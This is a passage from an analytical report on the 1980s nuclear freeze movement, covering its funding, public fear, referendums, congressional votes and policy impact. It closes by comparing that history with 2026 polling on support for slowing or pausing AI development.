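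The figure in the table's second row is almost certainly too high, because the St. Louis office opened only in December 1981 and cannot have been spending $100,000 a month by January. Even at that figure, the national campaign's share comes to less than a dollar per marcher in 1982 money. The largest cost was probably travel, which marchers mostly paid for themselves. The size of the crowd therefore depended less on how much money the campaign had than on how many people were willing to give up a Saturday and buy a bus ticket, and on whether someone nearby was selling tickets.

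### Did the money come before the growth?

| Period | The campaign | The money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–1980 | Forsberg publishes the Call, and Massachusetts holds the first ballot votes | Sponsoring groups pay their own staff; a few individuals give seed money |
| 1981 | First national conference; 16 town meetings vote yes | About $40,000 for the first year; Ploughshares begins |
| January–June 1982 | Vermont votes, resolutions in Congress, New York rally | Donors begin offering money unasked |
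| Mid-1982 to 1984 | More local groups, but no more crowds as large | National budget grows to $1.3 million; foundation grants reach $52 million; MacArthur begins |
| After November 1984 | The campaign shrinks | Large donations fall sharply |

The large donations followed the campaign's growth. Donors began calling after the Vermont votes had made the campaign famous, and foundation grants tripled over the next two years. The movement drew its biggest crowd in June 1982, before a large part of the money had arrived. If money had been driving the movement, that crowd should have come in 1983 or 1984, when the national office had 25 employees.

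The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936 and 1937, one of the other two campaigns Kleidman studied, had more money than the freeze but far fewer volunteers. Wealthy Quaker families gave it almost $2 million a year in 1984 dollars, about 50% more than the freeze had at its peak, and it employed 200 people. Kleidman estimates that it had 3,000 to 4,000 volunteers, while the freeze had 45,000 to 72,000. (His estimate for the freeze equals 25 to 40 people for each of 1,800 local groups, so he probably multiplied rather than counted.) The Emergency Peace Campaign's leaders thought the public already agreed with them, and they spent the money on lobbyists, publicists and speaking tours. They did not try to recruit a mass membership, so the comparison mainly shows that money did not bring in volunteers without a plan to recruit them.

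The effect of the small early donations is harder to judge. A few wealthy people paid for a coordinator, an office and a telephone when no foundation was interested, and $40,000 then may have done more good than $1 million in 1984. Without that money, activists in California or Indiana might still have copied the Massachusetts ballot question, since several of them had learned of it from magazines. But they would have had nobody to call for advice, and perhaps no national conference where they could agree on a common demand. We can't tell from the order of events how much that would have slowed them down.

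Later donors may have been reacting to the same events as the marchers, at roughly the same time, rather than simply rewarding the campaign's success. A grant officer at one of the major foundations told The Christian Science Monitor that the administration's early talk of a "limited" nuclear war was "very alarming" to people who understood nuclear weapons. Many of the marchers had heard the same talk. If so, foundations would have looked slower partly because most of them need months to approve a grant, while anyone who was free on a Saturday could join a march.

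## Cold War fear and the events that raised it

### From the NATO missile decision to "enough shovels"

The talk of limited nuclear war that alarmed donors and marchers in 1981 followed two years of worsening relations between Washington and Moscow. On December 12, 1979, NATO governments agreed to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Less than two weeks later, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock from nine minutes to midnight to seven. The clock shows how close the *Bulletin*'s editors think the world is to catastrophe, and Maar notes that it had not been so close to midnight since 1968.

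Carter also brought back registration for the military draft. In the summer of 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, which made limited nuclear war part of official US policy, and the news leaked almost immediately. The turn toward confrontation thus began under Carter, who had negotiated an arms control treaty, and Forsberg wrote the Call during this turn.

Reagan took the confrontation much further. At his first press conference as president, he said Soviet leaders "reserve unto themselves the right to commit any crime." His administration pursued the MX missile, the B-1 bomber, a new submarine missile and a record peacetime defense budget. In August 1981 it announced it would produce neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings. American opponents called the neutron bomb the "Republican bomb," and the Soviets called it the "capitalist bomb." Meyer points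 out that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger changed the standard for the nuclear arsenal from "sufficient," as it had been in the 1970s, to able to "prevail" in a war.

At first, much of the public liked the harder line. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* (Smith 1983) found that concern about Russia had grown since the early 1970s. People tended to think Carter had been too soft and were much more satisfied with Reagan, at least initially. Fear of the Soviet Union is different from fear of nuclear war, and it can shrink a peace movement. The first American movement against the bomb lost much of its support in the late 1940s as the Cold War advanced. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan could easily have hurt the freeze too.

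But officials then gave Americans reasons to fear their own government's plans. In October 1981 Reagan told reporters he could imagine the two sides exchanging tactical nuclear weapons on a battlefield without either superpower "pushing the button." According to Cortright, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Congress that American forces might set off a nuclear weapon "for demonstrative purposes" if a conventional war broke out in Europe. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, adds that a secret presidential directive leaked to the press, which described it as a plan for winning a long nuclear war. Americans came to see Reagan as more inclined than Carter to fight a nuclear war.

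T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense, made the best-remembered remark. He told Robert Scheer of the *Los Angeles Times* that people could survive a nuclear attack by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling dirt on top, and that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it."

The government also wanted cities to plan evacuations to the countryside in case an attack seemed likely, a policy called crisis relocation. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987), a survey for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, reports that 78 percent of Americans supported a national evacuation plan in 1978. But about 60 percent in the same survey did not think people in their own area would have enough time to leave. Crisis relocation made nuclear war a practical problem for local officials, who had to work out where thousands of people would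 go and by which roads.

### What the polls on fear measured

The best evidence on worry in the years before the New York rally comes from high school seniors. Every spring from 1976 to 1982, Jerald Bachman's group at the University of Michigan asked between 16,000 and 19,000 of them how often they worried about various national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports the results, which changed in much the same way for both sexes.

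| High school seniors | 1976 | 1982 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boys who worried "often" about nuclear war | 7.2% | 31.2% |
| Boys who "never" worried about it | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Boys who expected nuclear or biological annihilation in their lifetime | 23.1% | 35.3% |
| Girls who expected it | 20.2% | 36.0% |

The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war more than quadrupled, while the share who expected annihilation grew by about half. So nuclear war was on boys' minds much more, but they thought it only somewhat more likely. Beardslee describes the rise as steady, so it began well before Reagan took office or the freeze campaign existed.

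No pollster seems to have asked adults one question repeatedly throughout the same period. The available results, reported by Nehnevajsa, Santese, Cortright, Maar and *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, come from several surveys that worded their questions differently.

| Date | Pollster | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | Nehnevajsa | How likely is nuclear war? | 29% "likely" or "very likely" |
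| June 1981 | Gallup | Is the US likely to get into a nuclear war with the Soviet Union within ten years? | 47% likely |
| September 1981 | Gallup | Is nuclear war a real possibility? | 70% yes, including 30% who called the chances "good" or "certain" |
| March 1982 | *Newsweek* | Are Reagan's policies making nuclear war more likely? | About a third yes |
| End of 1983 | Gallup | What is the chance of a world war within ten years? | 52% said even or higher |

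The figures depend heavily on how the question was asked, so the table is weak evidence of a steep rise from 29 percent in 1978. In the summer of 1981 alone, different questions produced figures of 30, 47 and 70 percent. The 1978 survey also offered a "50-50" option, which almost 30 percent of people chose. Many of them would probably have said "likely" if the only choices had been "likely" and "unlikely."

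Nehnevajsa also converted answers from six surveys into an index of how likely people thought nuclear war was, where 0 meant very unlikely and 1 very likely. The index stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 from 1963 to 1987, and was almost exactly the same in 1987 as in 1978. But the series had no survey between 1978 and 1987, so it would have missed a rise in the early 1980s that had faded by 1987. Such swings can happen, since the share of people who told Gallup that the odds of a world war were even or worse fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. Kause and colleagues (2026) mapped studies of what people believe and feel about nuclear weapons and concluded that they are still too scattered to form a coherent field.

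Americans' expectations of surviving a nuclear war fell over decades. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found this to be the only major change in Americans' beliefs about nuclear war since 1945. About 40 percent rated their own chances of surviving as poor in the 1950s, and about 70 percent did by 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent also thought the military could prevent heavy damage. Jones's advice about shovels might have sounded reasonable to many people then, but by 1982 most Americans no longer believed it.

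### Doctors, Schell, Ground Zero and Europe

Many Americans heard from a local doctor what a nuclear bomb would do to their city. Physicians for Social Responsibility's best-known talk, which activists called the "bombing run," described an explosion over the audience's city. The speaker went outward from the center, explaining who would die at each distance, which hospitals would be destroyed, and how few burn beds the whole country had.

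Fiske's review suggests why this worked. When interviewers asked Americans to describe nuclear war, their answers contained about twice as much abstract content, such as "utter destruction" or "nobody left," as concrete content. They also talked more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Antinuclear activists pictured much more concrete things, such as burning buildings, screaming and dismembered bodies. The doctors' talks gave ordinary listeners the kind of images that activists already had. However, Fiske's evidence is a correlation, and she thinks the influence probably runs both ways, with frequent thinking about nuclear war also producing such images.

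In February 1982, *The New Yorker* published three essays by Jonathan Schell, which became the book *The Fate of the Earth* that spring. Schell described a one-megaton bomb exploding over the Empire State Building, then argued that a full-scale war could make humanity extinct. Maar counts more than 100 books on nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982, and considers Schell's the most prominent.

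Ground Zero Week ran from April 18 to 25, 1982. Its sponsors included the National Education Association, the United Auto Workers and the National Council of Churches, and its organizers wanted to show that American cities had no defense against nuclear attack. Molander's paperback for the occasion, *Nuclear War: What's in It for You?*, was already in its third printing. Maar says millions of people took part by attending events, watching films or reading the book.

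The White House took this seriously. That week, Reagan said his "heart and soul" were in sympathy with people who talked about the horrors of nuclear war, though he still opposed a freeze. His national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that month that the freeze "may be the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. Red Cavaney, another White House official, warned that the movement would probably "capture the public debate at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs." Forsberg ranked the issue similarly, but Cavaney's assessment is more convincing because he was trying to defeat her campaign.

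Americans also saw news of marches in Europe, with about 250,000 people in Bonn in October 1981 and about 400,000 in Amsterdam in November. The Amsterdam crowd was nearly 3 percent of the Dutch population, while the New York crowd the next June was about 0.3 percent of the US population. The Netherlands is small enough that most people could get to Amsterdam and back in a day. It was also one of the five countries due to receive the new NATO missiles.

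Until early 1982, according to Santese, both the American press and the Reagan administration paid more attention to these marches than to the freeze. One of the first *Washington Post* articles on the campaign noted that, unlike the European movement, the freeze was not a mass movement. In November 1981, about four months before he responded to the freeze campaign, Reagan offered to cancel the NATO missiles if the Soviets scrapped all their missiles of similar range. The offer was partly a response to the European marchers, and his advisers expected the Soviets to refuse it.

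It is hard to tell how many Americans joined the campaign because of the European protests. The Massachusetts vote and the first Vermont town meetings came before the big European marches, so the campaign did not begin by imitating them. The marches may well have shown Americans that respectable people in allied countries were protesting too, but Reagan and Haig made their remarks about limited war in the same months. Anyone whose worry grew that autumn could have been reacting to the marches or to the remarks.

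### From worry to a bus ticket

Fiske writes that "most people do nothing" about their fear of nuclear war. Most Americans did not write to Congress, join groups, give money or sign petitions. Most did not often worry about nuclear war either, though they expected to die if it happened.

The 30 percent of adults who had told Gallup the chances of nuclear war were "good" or "certain" amounted to about 50 million people. If all 750,000 people at the New York rally came from that group, only about one in 65 of its members marched. A small change in that rate would have changed the size of the crowd more than a large change in the number of frightened people. If another 10 percent of adults had become equally frightened and marched at the same rate, they would have added 250,000 people. If one in 33 of the original group had marched, the crowd would have doubled.

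In the studies Fiske reviewed, activists differed from everyone else mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often, on the order of several minutes a day, and believed that citizens acting together could help prevent it. They also had friends and family who supported their activism. The events of 1979 to 1982 made people think about nuclear war more often, but frightening news would not obviously make anyone feel more capable of stopping it. The freeze campaign could help people feel more capable by giving them a petition to sign, a town meeting to attend and neighbors to go with.

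ABC's film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear attack on Kansas, was close to a natural experiment in raising fear without such a campaign. About 100 million people watched it in November 1983. Studies that Fiske reviewed found that people thought more about nuclear war afterwards, whether or not they had seen the film, but the effect faded after several weeks. Opinions on nuclear policy did not measurably change, and viewers did not send the White House or Congress a large number of letters. Some called a toll-free number or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly for information. A group with a local chapter could turn a caller into a volunteer if it called back while they were still worried.

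Fear doesn't seem to have made people feel helpless, at least among the young. In a 1983 survey of 913 California students, those most worried about nuclear war were also more hopeful that people could prevent it. A Toronto study the next year found that students who felt daily fear were more likely than others to believe they could influence politics. Perhaps people who feel able to do something about a danger find it easier to think about it. The California students as a whole still rated bad grades a bigger worry than nuclear war.

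In the 1982 survey of high school seniors, 46 percent of Black students expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34 percent of white students, so a lack of fear among Black Americans does not explain why the freeze movement was mostly white. This fits Anne Braden's view that the movement stayed that way because white peace groups lacked ties to Black organizations.

### Meyer's explanation of protest waves

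Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, begins by asking why protest against American nuclear weapons policy spread only occasionally, even though the policy was relatively stable for four decades and small groups protested against it the whole time. *Protest Cycles and Political Process* identifies four waves of widespread protest in the United States after 1945.

Meyer's explanation focuses on specialists who take their case outside government when they are losing it inside. They usually do not get everything they want, but they trust the government to hear them and avoid gross mistakes. They lose that trust when policy turns sharply against them. Meyer thinks they then turn to the public more out of desperation than faith in democracy, since mass movements are slow and unpredictable. Their warnings reach a public that the new policy has already alarmed. Churches, schools and other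 groups then join in, each using its usual methods. Once the government appears to be managing the danger again, the movement's demand seems less urgent and its coalition becomes harder to hold together.

Molander fits this account well, since he had served three presidents and founded Ground Zero just as the government was turning away from arms control. Forsberg and Kehler fit less well, because neither had much access to the government to lose. The Call also came out while Carter was still president, although Meyer counts the failure of SALT II among the policy shifts that can set off a wave. But if shifts that mild are enough, many similar ones occurred in years without a wave, and the theory is hard to test.

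*The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) gives another reason to doubt the experts' influence on public opinion. It reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 and found that public attitudes to arms control were fairly stable. When attitudes changed, it was in response to events that people learned about directly from the media, and the review found no evidence that opinions spread from experts to the public. If Graham is right, Reagan's and Haig's remarks probably changed more minds than former officials' criticism of them did. The experts may have mattered more for making the campaign respectable.

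A resource mobilization theorist could reply that Americans had always been afraid of nuclear war, so fear cannot explain a crowd in 1982. Nehnevajsa's flat index supports this, as does Fiske's finding that most beliefs about nuclear war had barely changed since 1945. The present day does too, since there is no mass movement against the bomb even though 80 percent of Americans are concerned about Russia having nuclear weapons, according to YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war*. The theorist could add that organizations had worked to raise the fear of 1982 by booking halls for the doctors' talks and sending materials to 650 communities for Ground Zero Week. Meyer himself partly credits determined organizers for protest waves, and cites McCarthy and Zald on the need for professional organizations to sustain a campaign.

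This reply is strong on how likely people thought nuclear war was, but weaker on how much they worried about it. Worry among high school seniors was rising from 1976, four years before the Call and five before the freeze campaign hired anyone. Organizers may have added to it, especially by the spring of 1982, but they can't have started it. Many of the same peace groups had tried and failed to start a mass movement in the late 1970s, when fewer people were worried. On balance, the evidence favors Meyer's explanation of why the freeze spread when it did. The resource mobilization view better explains why some worried people took a bus to New York when most did not.

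### A danger with a precedent

Everyone who argued about the freeze agreed on what a nuclear bomb does to a city, because two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The doctors could base their talks on injuries people had suffered there. Even Jones, who claimed that most Americans would survive an attack, couldn't question whether the weapons worked.

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were becoming less vivid as proof of what nuclear weapons could do. In October 1981, the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Initiates Petition Drive* (1981) pointed out that people old enough to have fully grasped the significance of the bombings were in their mid-fifties. Fiske found that Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering, while Americans imagining a nuclear war talked mostly about wrecked buildings. Many marchers in 1982 had been born after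 the war and knew about the bombings only from books, films and speakers.

Hiroshima showed what nuclear weapons would do if someone used them, but nobody had seen a war between two nuclear powers or knew whether one would ever happen. Schell's warning about extinction was also a forecast, based on scientists' estimates of what thousands of explosions would do to the ozone layer and the food supply. The freeze campaign therefore had to persuade people that a familiar disaster might happen again on a much larger scale. Campaigners for an AI pause usually have a harder case to make, because the worst harms they warn about would come from systems that do not exist yet, and people can reasonably doubt that such systems would be dangerous at all.

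The fallout scare of the 1950s shows that a new danger can become familiar quite quickly. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes radioactive rain falling on Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, turning up in wheat and milk in 1959. Parents could worry about their children's milk without having to imagine a future war. After the 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, most of the public stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons for over a decade, although both countries kept building them.

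## What happened after June 1982

### The referendums of 1982

The New York rally drew the freeze campaign's biggest crowd, but far more people backed the freeze at the polls that autumn. Wisconsin voted on it in September 1982, and nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties voted on November 2. Wittner writes that about a third of the US electorate had the chance to vote, and calls it the largest referendum on a single issue in American history. The freeze won in nine of the ten states and in all but three of the cities and counties. Santese cites the campaign's own count, in which about 19 million people voted and 60 percent of them supported the freeze.

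The returns below come from Ballotpedia's *1982 ballot measures* and the site's separate pages on Wisconsin, New Jersey and Rhode Island.

| State | Yes | No | Yes share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin (September) | 641,514 | 205,018 | 75.8% |
| New Jersey | 1,250,468 | 643,780 | 66.0% |
| Oregon | 623,089 | 387,907 | 61.6% |
| Rhode Island | 169,660 | 119,453 | 58.7% |
| Michigan | 1,585,809 | 1,216,172 | 56.6% |
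| California | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 | 52.3% |
| Arizona | 273,146 | 331,985 | 45.1% |

(Arizona's result was probably worse than this. Ballotpedia gives exactly the same number of no votes for the freeze and for a voter registration measure, so one of the two is likely a copying error. If about 670,000 people voted on the freeze, as they did on most of the state's other measures, only about 41 percent said yes.)

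In polls that year, 72 percent of people supported the freeze and 20 percent opposed it, so about 78 percent of those with an opinion were in favor. The vote in Wisconsin came close to that, but the ballot question only asked the government to "work vigorously to negotiate." Support was much lower in the November votes. Reagan's officials had campaigned against the freeze in the states that were voting, and it only narrowly passed in California, where he had spoken against it himself. Perhaps some people who liked the idea voted no after hearing the case against it. Midterm voters also differ from the people who answer polls.

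The 60 percent in favor was almost the same as the 59 percent in western Massachusetts in 1980, although after two years of organizing more than a hundred times as many people voted on a freeze. That would be expected if organizers had mostly found existing supporters rather than persuaded new ones. But the electorates were very different, so the match may be a coincidence.

Californians evidently also considered the freeze worth voting on. Of the 15 statewide measures on the November ballot, only those on handgun control and bottle deposits drew more votes.

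### What the House passed

Congress had taken up the freeze in the spring of 1982 partly because the administration's delay in offering its own strategic arms proposal had "left a void" (Congressional Research Service 1982). Reagan began to fill it on May 9, when he proposed the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). In August, after a nine-hour debate, the House voted 204 to 202 for a substitute that backed reductions to equal levels instead of an immediate freeze.

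The Democrats gained seats in November and tried again. The second debate took 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution* (1983), and on May 4, 1983, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. By then, Cortright notes, it had grown from 16 lines to 152. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* summarizes the final text, which included these provisions:

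- The United States could keep modernizing and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement.
- NATO could go ahead with its new missiles in Europe if there was no agreement.
- Even under a freeze, each side could replace weapons one for one with others of the same type.
- The freeze on delivery systems did not cover submarines.
- The country would maintain a research program to assure the "superiority" of its nuclear deterrent.

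Most versions of the freeze allowed old weapons to be replaced with the same type, so permitting this was a minor concession. The first provision mattered much more, because it let the buildup continue for as long as negotiations took. Another amendment would have cancelled the freeze if reductions did not follow within a "reasonable, specified period of time," which the negotiators would define.

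Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told the House that both hawks and doves could read whatever they liked into the resolution. The Republican leader, Bob Michel, compared it to "50 pounds of jello." In a statement the next day, Reagan welcomed the amendments but said the text was too inconsistent to interpret (Reagan Library, 1983). The resolution was not binding, and NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that he would almost certainly have vetoed it anyway.

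He never had to. On October 31, 1983, the Senate killed a freeze proposal from Edward Kennedy by 58 votes to 40. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) adds that senators signaled support the same night for Reagan's alternative, a "build-down," in which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones. Kennedy tried again in October 1984 and lost by 55 to 42, according to Voteview. (Schell's essay in The Nation says that a diluted freeze passed both houses, but the Senate never passed one.)

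### Star Wars and the 1984 election

On March 23, 1983, a week after the House debate opened, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to research defenses against nuclear missiles. Reporters soon called it "Star Wars." Reagan said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete," a goal that sounded more ambitious than a freeze. Santese argues that the speech was partly an attempt to take over the movement's message. An interdepartmental White House group had been working since 1982 on ways to show that Reagan shared the public's fear of nuclear war. Schell thinks Reagan also sincerely wanted to abolish the weapons.

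SDI was a difficult target for the campaign because it had no missiles, sites or deployment date, and the campaign's leaders thought people would not turn out against a research project. They added warnings about SDI to their fact sheets but organized no public events. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters then asked about SDI instead.

All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and the party put it in its platform. The campaign's political action committee, Freeze Voter, mobilized thousands of volunteers for the nominee, Walter Mondale, and congressional candidates. Mondale lost to Reagan, who won 59 percent of the vote and 49 states.

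Cortright says the freeze still had the support of 70 percent or more. If 70 percent of the people who voted supported it, then at least 29 percent of all voters, or about half of Reagan's supporters, favored a freeze and also voted for him. Some of them presumably cared more about the economy. Others may have thought Reagan would deal with the danger, since he had met the Soviet foreign minister just before the election and was promising to negotiate. Kehler thought the Reagan who won in 1984 was "quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980."

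### Smaller crowds, more money

The campaign kept growing after the New York rally. Between June 1982 and November 1983, the number of city councils that had endorsed the freeze roughly tripled, to more than 370, and the number of state legislatures in which one or both houses had endorsed it roughly doubled, to 23. Voters in four Connecticut towns and in Concord, New Hampshire, approved it in November 1983, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'ayes' and 'nays' in state referendums*. The Democratic pollster Patrick Caddell had just called it "the most significant citizens' movement of the last century."

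Foundation grants tripled between 1982 and 1984, but there was no second crowd like the one in New York. This is weaker evidence against money as a cause of the turnout than it looks, because the campaign did not spend the new money on another national rally. Cortright says activists turned mostly to local events after 1982, and to elections and lobbying. A second national rally in 1983 would have been a much better test.

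Membership in SANE, the Council for a Livable World and similar groups peaked in 1986, four years after the rally and about two years after large donations to the freeze campaign began to fall. Activists could still get a big response to a small request. In 1985 SANE and the freeze campaign collected more than a million signatures in three months for a ban on nuclear tests, and a delegation took them to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, at his first summit with Reagan. Some activists went much further, and police arrested more than 13,000 people at the Nevada nuclear test site between 1985 and 1988.

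The freeze campaign was fading by then. It merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined group took the name Peace Action in 1993, by its own account. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, surveyed more than 400 peace groups in 1988 and heard back from almost 250 of them in 1992.

| Median | 1988 | 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members, larger groups | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Annual spending, larger groups | $85,000 | $110,700 |
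| Members, smaller groups | 63 | 45 |
| Annual spending, smaller groups | $6,250 | $2,800 |

The larger groups lost a third of their members while their spending rose by 30 percent, or about 10 percent after inflation. The 1992 figures cover only groups that survived and replied, so the whole movement surely did worse. Still, an organization could evidently maintain its budget for years while its membership shrank. JM Fund's *Wisconsin Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign Education Fund* (1989) records a grant to a state freeze group in April 1989, almost seven years after the rally.

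Money therefore seems to have paid for the movement's staffed work, such as membership drives, petitions and lobbying, but there is little sign that it could bring back the crowds.

### Why the protests faded

One explanation is that the campaign succeeded in Congress too early. Its leaders had wanted to stay out of Washington for longer, but they could hardly do so once politicians were rewriting their proposal. Cortright describes the debate that followed as unplanned and frustrating. It took up a year of the campaign's attention and ended in a resolution that supporters could celebrate but that changed nothing. Someone who had marched in 1982 could reasonably have thought that Congress was now dealing with the problem.

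Reagan's softer language probably helped to calm people as well, but he adopted it before the New York protest. He first said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, and told protesters in the same radio address that he was with them. He proposed START three weeks later, and about 750,000 people still came to New York in June. If his new tone weakened the movement, it did so gradually, as he repeated it and stopped making casual remarks about limited war.

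Wittner attributes the campaign's decline partly to a rapid fall in news coverage after 1983. Coverage had helped the campaign grow after the Vermont votes. But reporters had less to cover once the campaign stopped producing record crowds and surprise votes, so the fall in coverage may have been more a result of the decline than a cause.

Activists also disagreed about strategy. After the House vote, some wanted a "quick freeze" that would begin by cutting off money for nuclear tests, instead of another symbolic resolution. Bradford Martin argues, in a chapter published by Macmillan, that because the movement lacked a militant wing, politicians could co-opt it more easily and it won fewer real concessions. Maar thinks Reagan's victory in 1984 did the campaign "irreparable damage." The disputes and the election defeat may well have sped up the decline, but they mostly came after the movement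 had drawn its biggest crowd.

Fear of nuclear war fits the timing better. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, finds that people's sense of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* was broadcast in November 1983, though Gallup found it was still common at the end of that year. Anger at the military buildup may also have eased, since people who wanted Reagan to spend less had largely won the public over. Schell cites CBS and *New York Times* polls in which support for higher military spending fell from 61 percent in 1981 to 16 percent in 1985.

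The decline therefore suggests that strong feeling did more than money or broad approval to produce the 1982 crowd. Approval stayed above 70 percent and the organizations got richer, but people became less afraid and had more reason to think someone was handling the danger. Meyer's theory of protest waves predicts roughly this. We can't know how many people would have come if organizers had spent 18 months preparing a second rally while fear was still high.

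### Did the movement change policy?

Wittner and Cortright both think the movement pushed Reagan toward arms control. Wittner has good evidence that the White House was worried. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's defense plans. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter" he might go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Santese's archival work supports their conclusion. Officials discussed how to regain control of the nuclear debate, and Reagan announced START before finishing the buildup he thought should come first.

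Cortright, who took part in these campaigns, stresses that the administration moderated its position before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He also points to two results in Congress that are easier to trace than a president's change of heart:

- **The MX missile.** The Carter and Reagan administrations planned 200. SANE, Common Cause and other groups lobbied against it for years, and Congress finally limited it to 50 in 1985. Some members, including Al Gore, traded their votes for the missile for a more flexible position in arms talks.
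- **Nuclear tests.** The House voted in 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but the Senate did not agree. In 1992 both houses passed a nine-month moratorium and set an end date for testing. President George H. W. Bush opposed it but signed, because its sponsors had attached it to a bill with $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas.

The test moratorium was one of the three halts Forsberg had asked for in 1980. But it came in 1992, ten years after the New York rally and five years after the freeze campaign merged with SANE, and by then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The MX also had opponents who were not peace activists, such as ranchers in Utah and Nevada. Even so, these are the movement's best claims to have changed what the government did.

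The campaign has a weaker claim to credit for the big treaties. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, including those that Europeans had protested against. By Cortright's own account, the talks were largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power. Meyer, who is generally sympathetic to the movement, agrees in a 2026 Politics Outdoors blog post, *Froze and reversed the arms race*, that Gorbachev "made those agreements possible."

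Wittner replies that the movement also influenced Gorbachev. Gorbachev often met Western activists, and he said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations, doctors and scientists. But he had an obvious reason to flatter Western audiences. Many of the groups he meant were also European or international, so the American freeze campaign deserves only part of the credit.

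Reagan's supporters credit American strength. The premise of his policy, as Mackay summarized it, was that Moscow would not reduce its forces to an equitable level unless it faced an American buildup. NATO began deploying its missiles in 1983 despite huge protests, and four years later the Soviets agreed to scrap their missiles in exchange for the removal of NATO's. But Reagan had offered almost the same deal in 1981, and Soviet leaders had refused it both before and after the deployment began. The buildup may have made the deal more attractive, but it did not produce one until the Soviet leadership changed.

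Both the protesters and the president could claim credit for the 1987 treaty, since demonstrators had carried placards against both sides' missiles. Cortright remembers that the German Greens were still glum about it at a conference that year, because they had failed to stop the deployment and did not see the treaty as their success.

A researcher who had joined several AI protests later estimated, in a study of precedents for restraining AI, that the freeze protests made Reagan's shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely and the treaties that followed 5 to 15 points more likely. The researcher spent only a few hours on each case and warned that important history might be missing. The estimate also rests on much the same evidence as Wittner's view, including the remark to Shultz, so it is not independent support for that view. The ranges are one person's rough judgment, but the much lower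 estimate for the treaties seems right, because Reagan had to answer to American voters, while a treaty also needed a Soviet leader who would sign it.

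## Support, organizations, money and turnout for an AI pause in 2026

### What Americans think of the pace of AI

Pollsters in the 1980s asked people directly about a nuclear freeze, and more than 70 percent supported it. The main American polls on AI in the autumn of 2026 asked less specific questions, such as whether AI is developing too fast or should have to meet safety standards. They show public unease but measure support for a pause only indirectly.

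AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the main results, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds detail. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) collects figures from Quinnipiac University, Gallup and a second AP-NORC poll.

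| Pollster and dates (2026) | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Do you support independent safety standards even if they slow development? | 86% yes |
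| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | Do you support building an AI data center in your community? | 21% yes, 72% no |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | Is AI among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% yes |
| Gallup, October 1–19 (registered voters) | How important is data center construction to your vote for Congress? | 30% "extremely" important |

The 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast include 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The general idea of slowing AI therefore has majority support in both parties, as the freeze did.

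People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to halt, however. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a mid-September poll, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow development rather than stop it. Some of the people who want a slowdown would presumably accept a pause, which stops development at least for a while, as one way to achieve it, and others would think it went too far.

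Quinnipiac's 86 percent figure comes closest to measuring support for a conditional pause. But the question didn't measure how much slowing people would tolerate. Someone picturing a three-month delay for testing and someone who wanted a ten-year halt could both have said yes.

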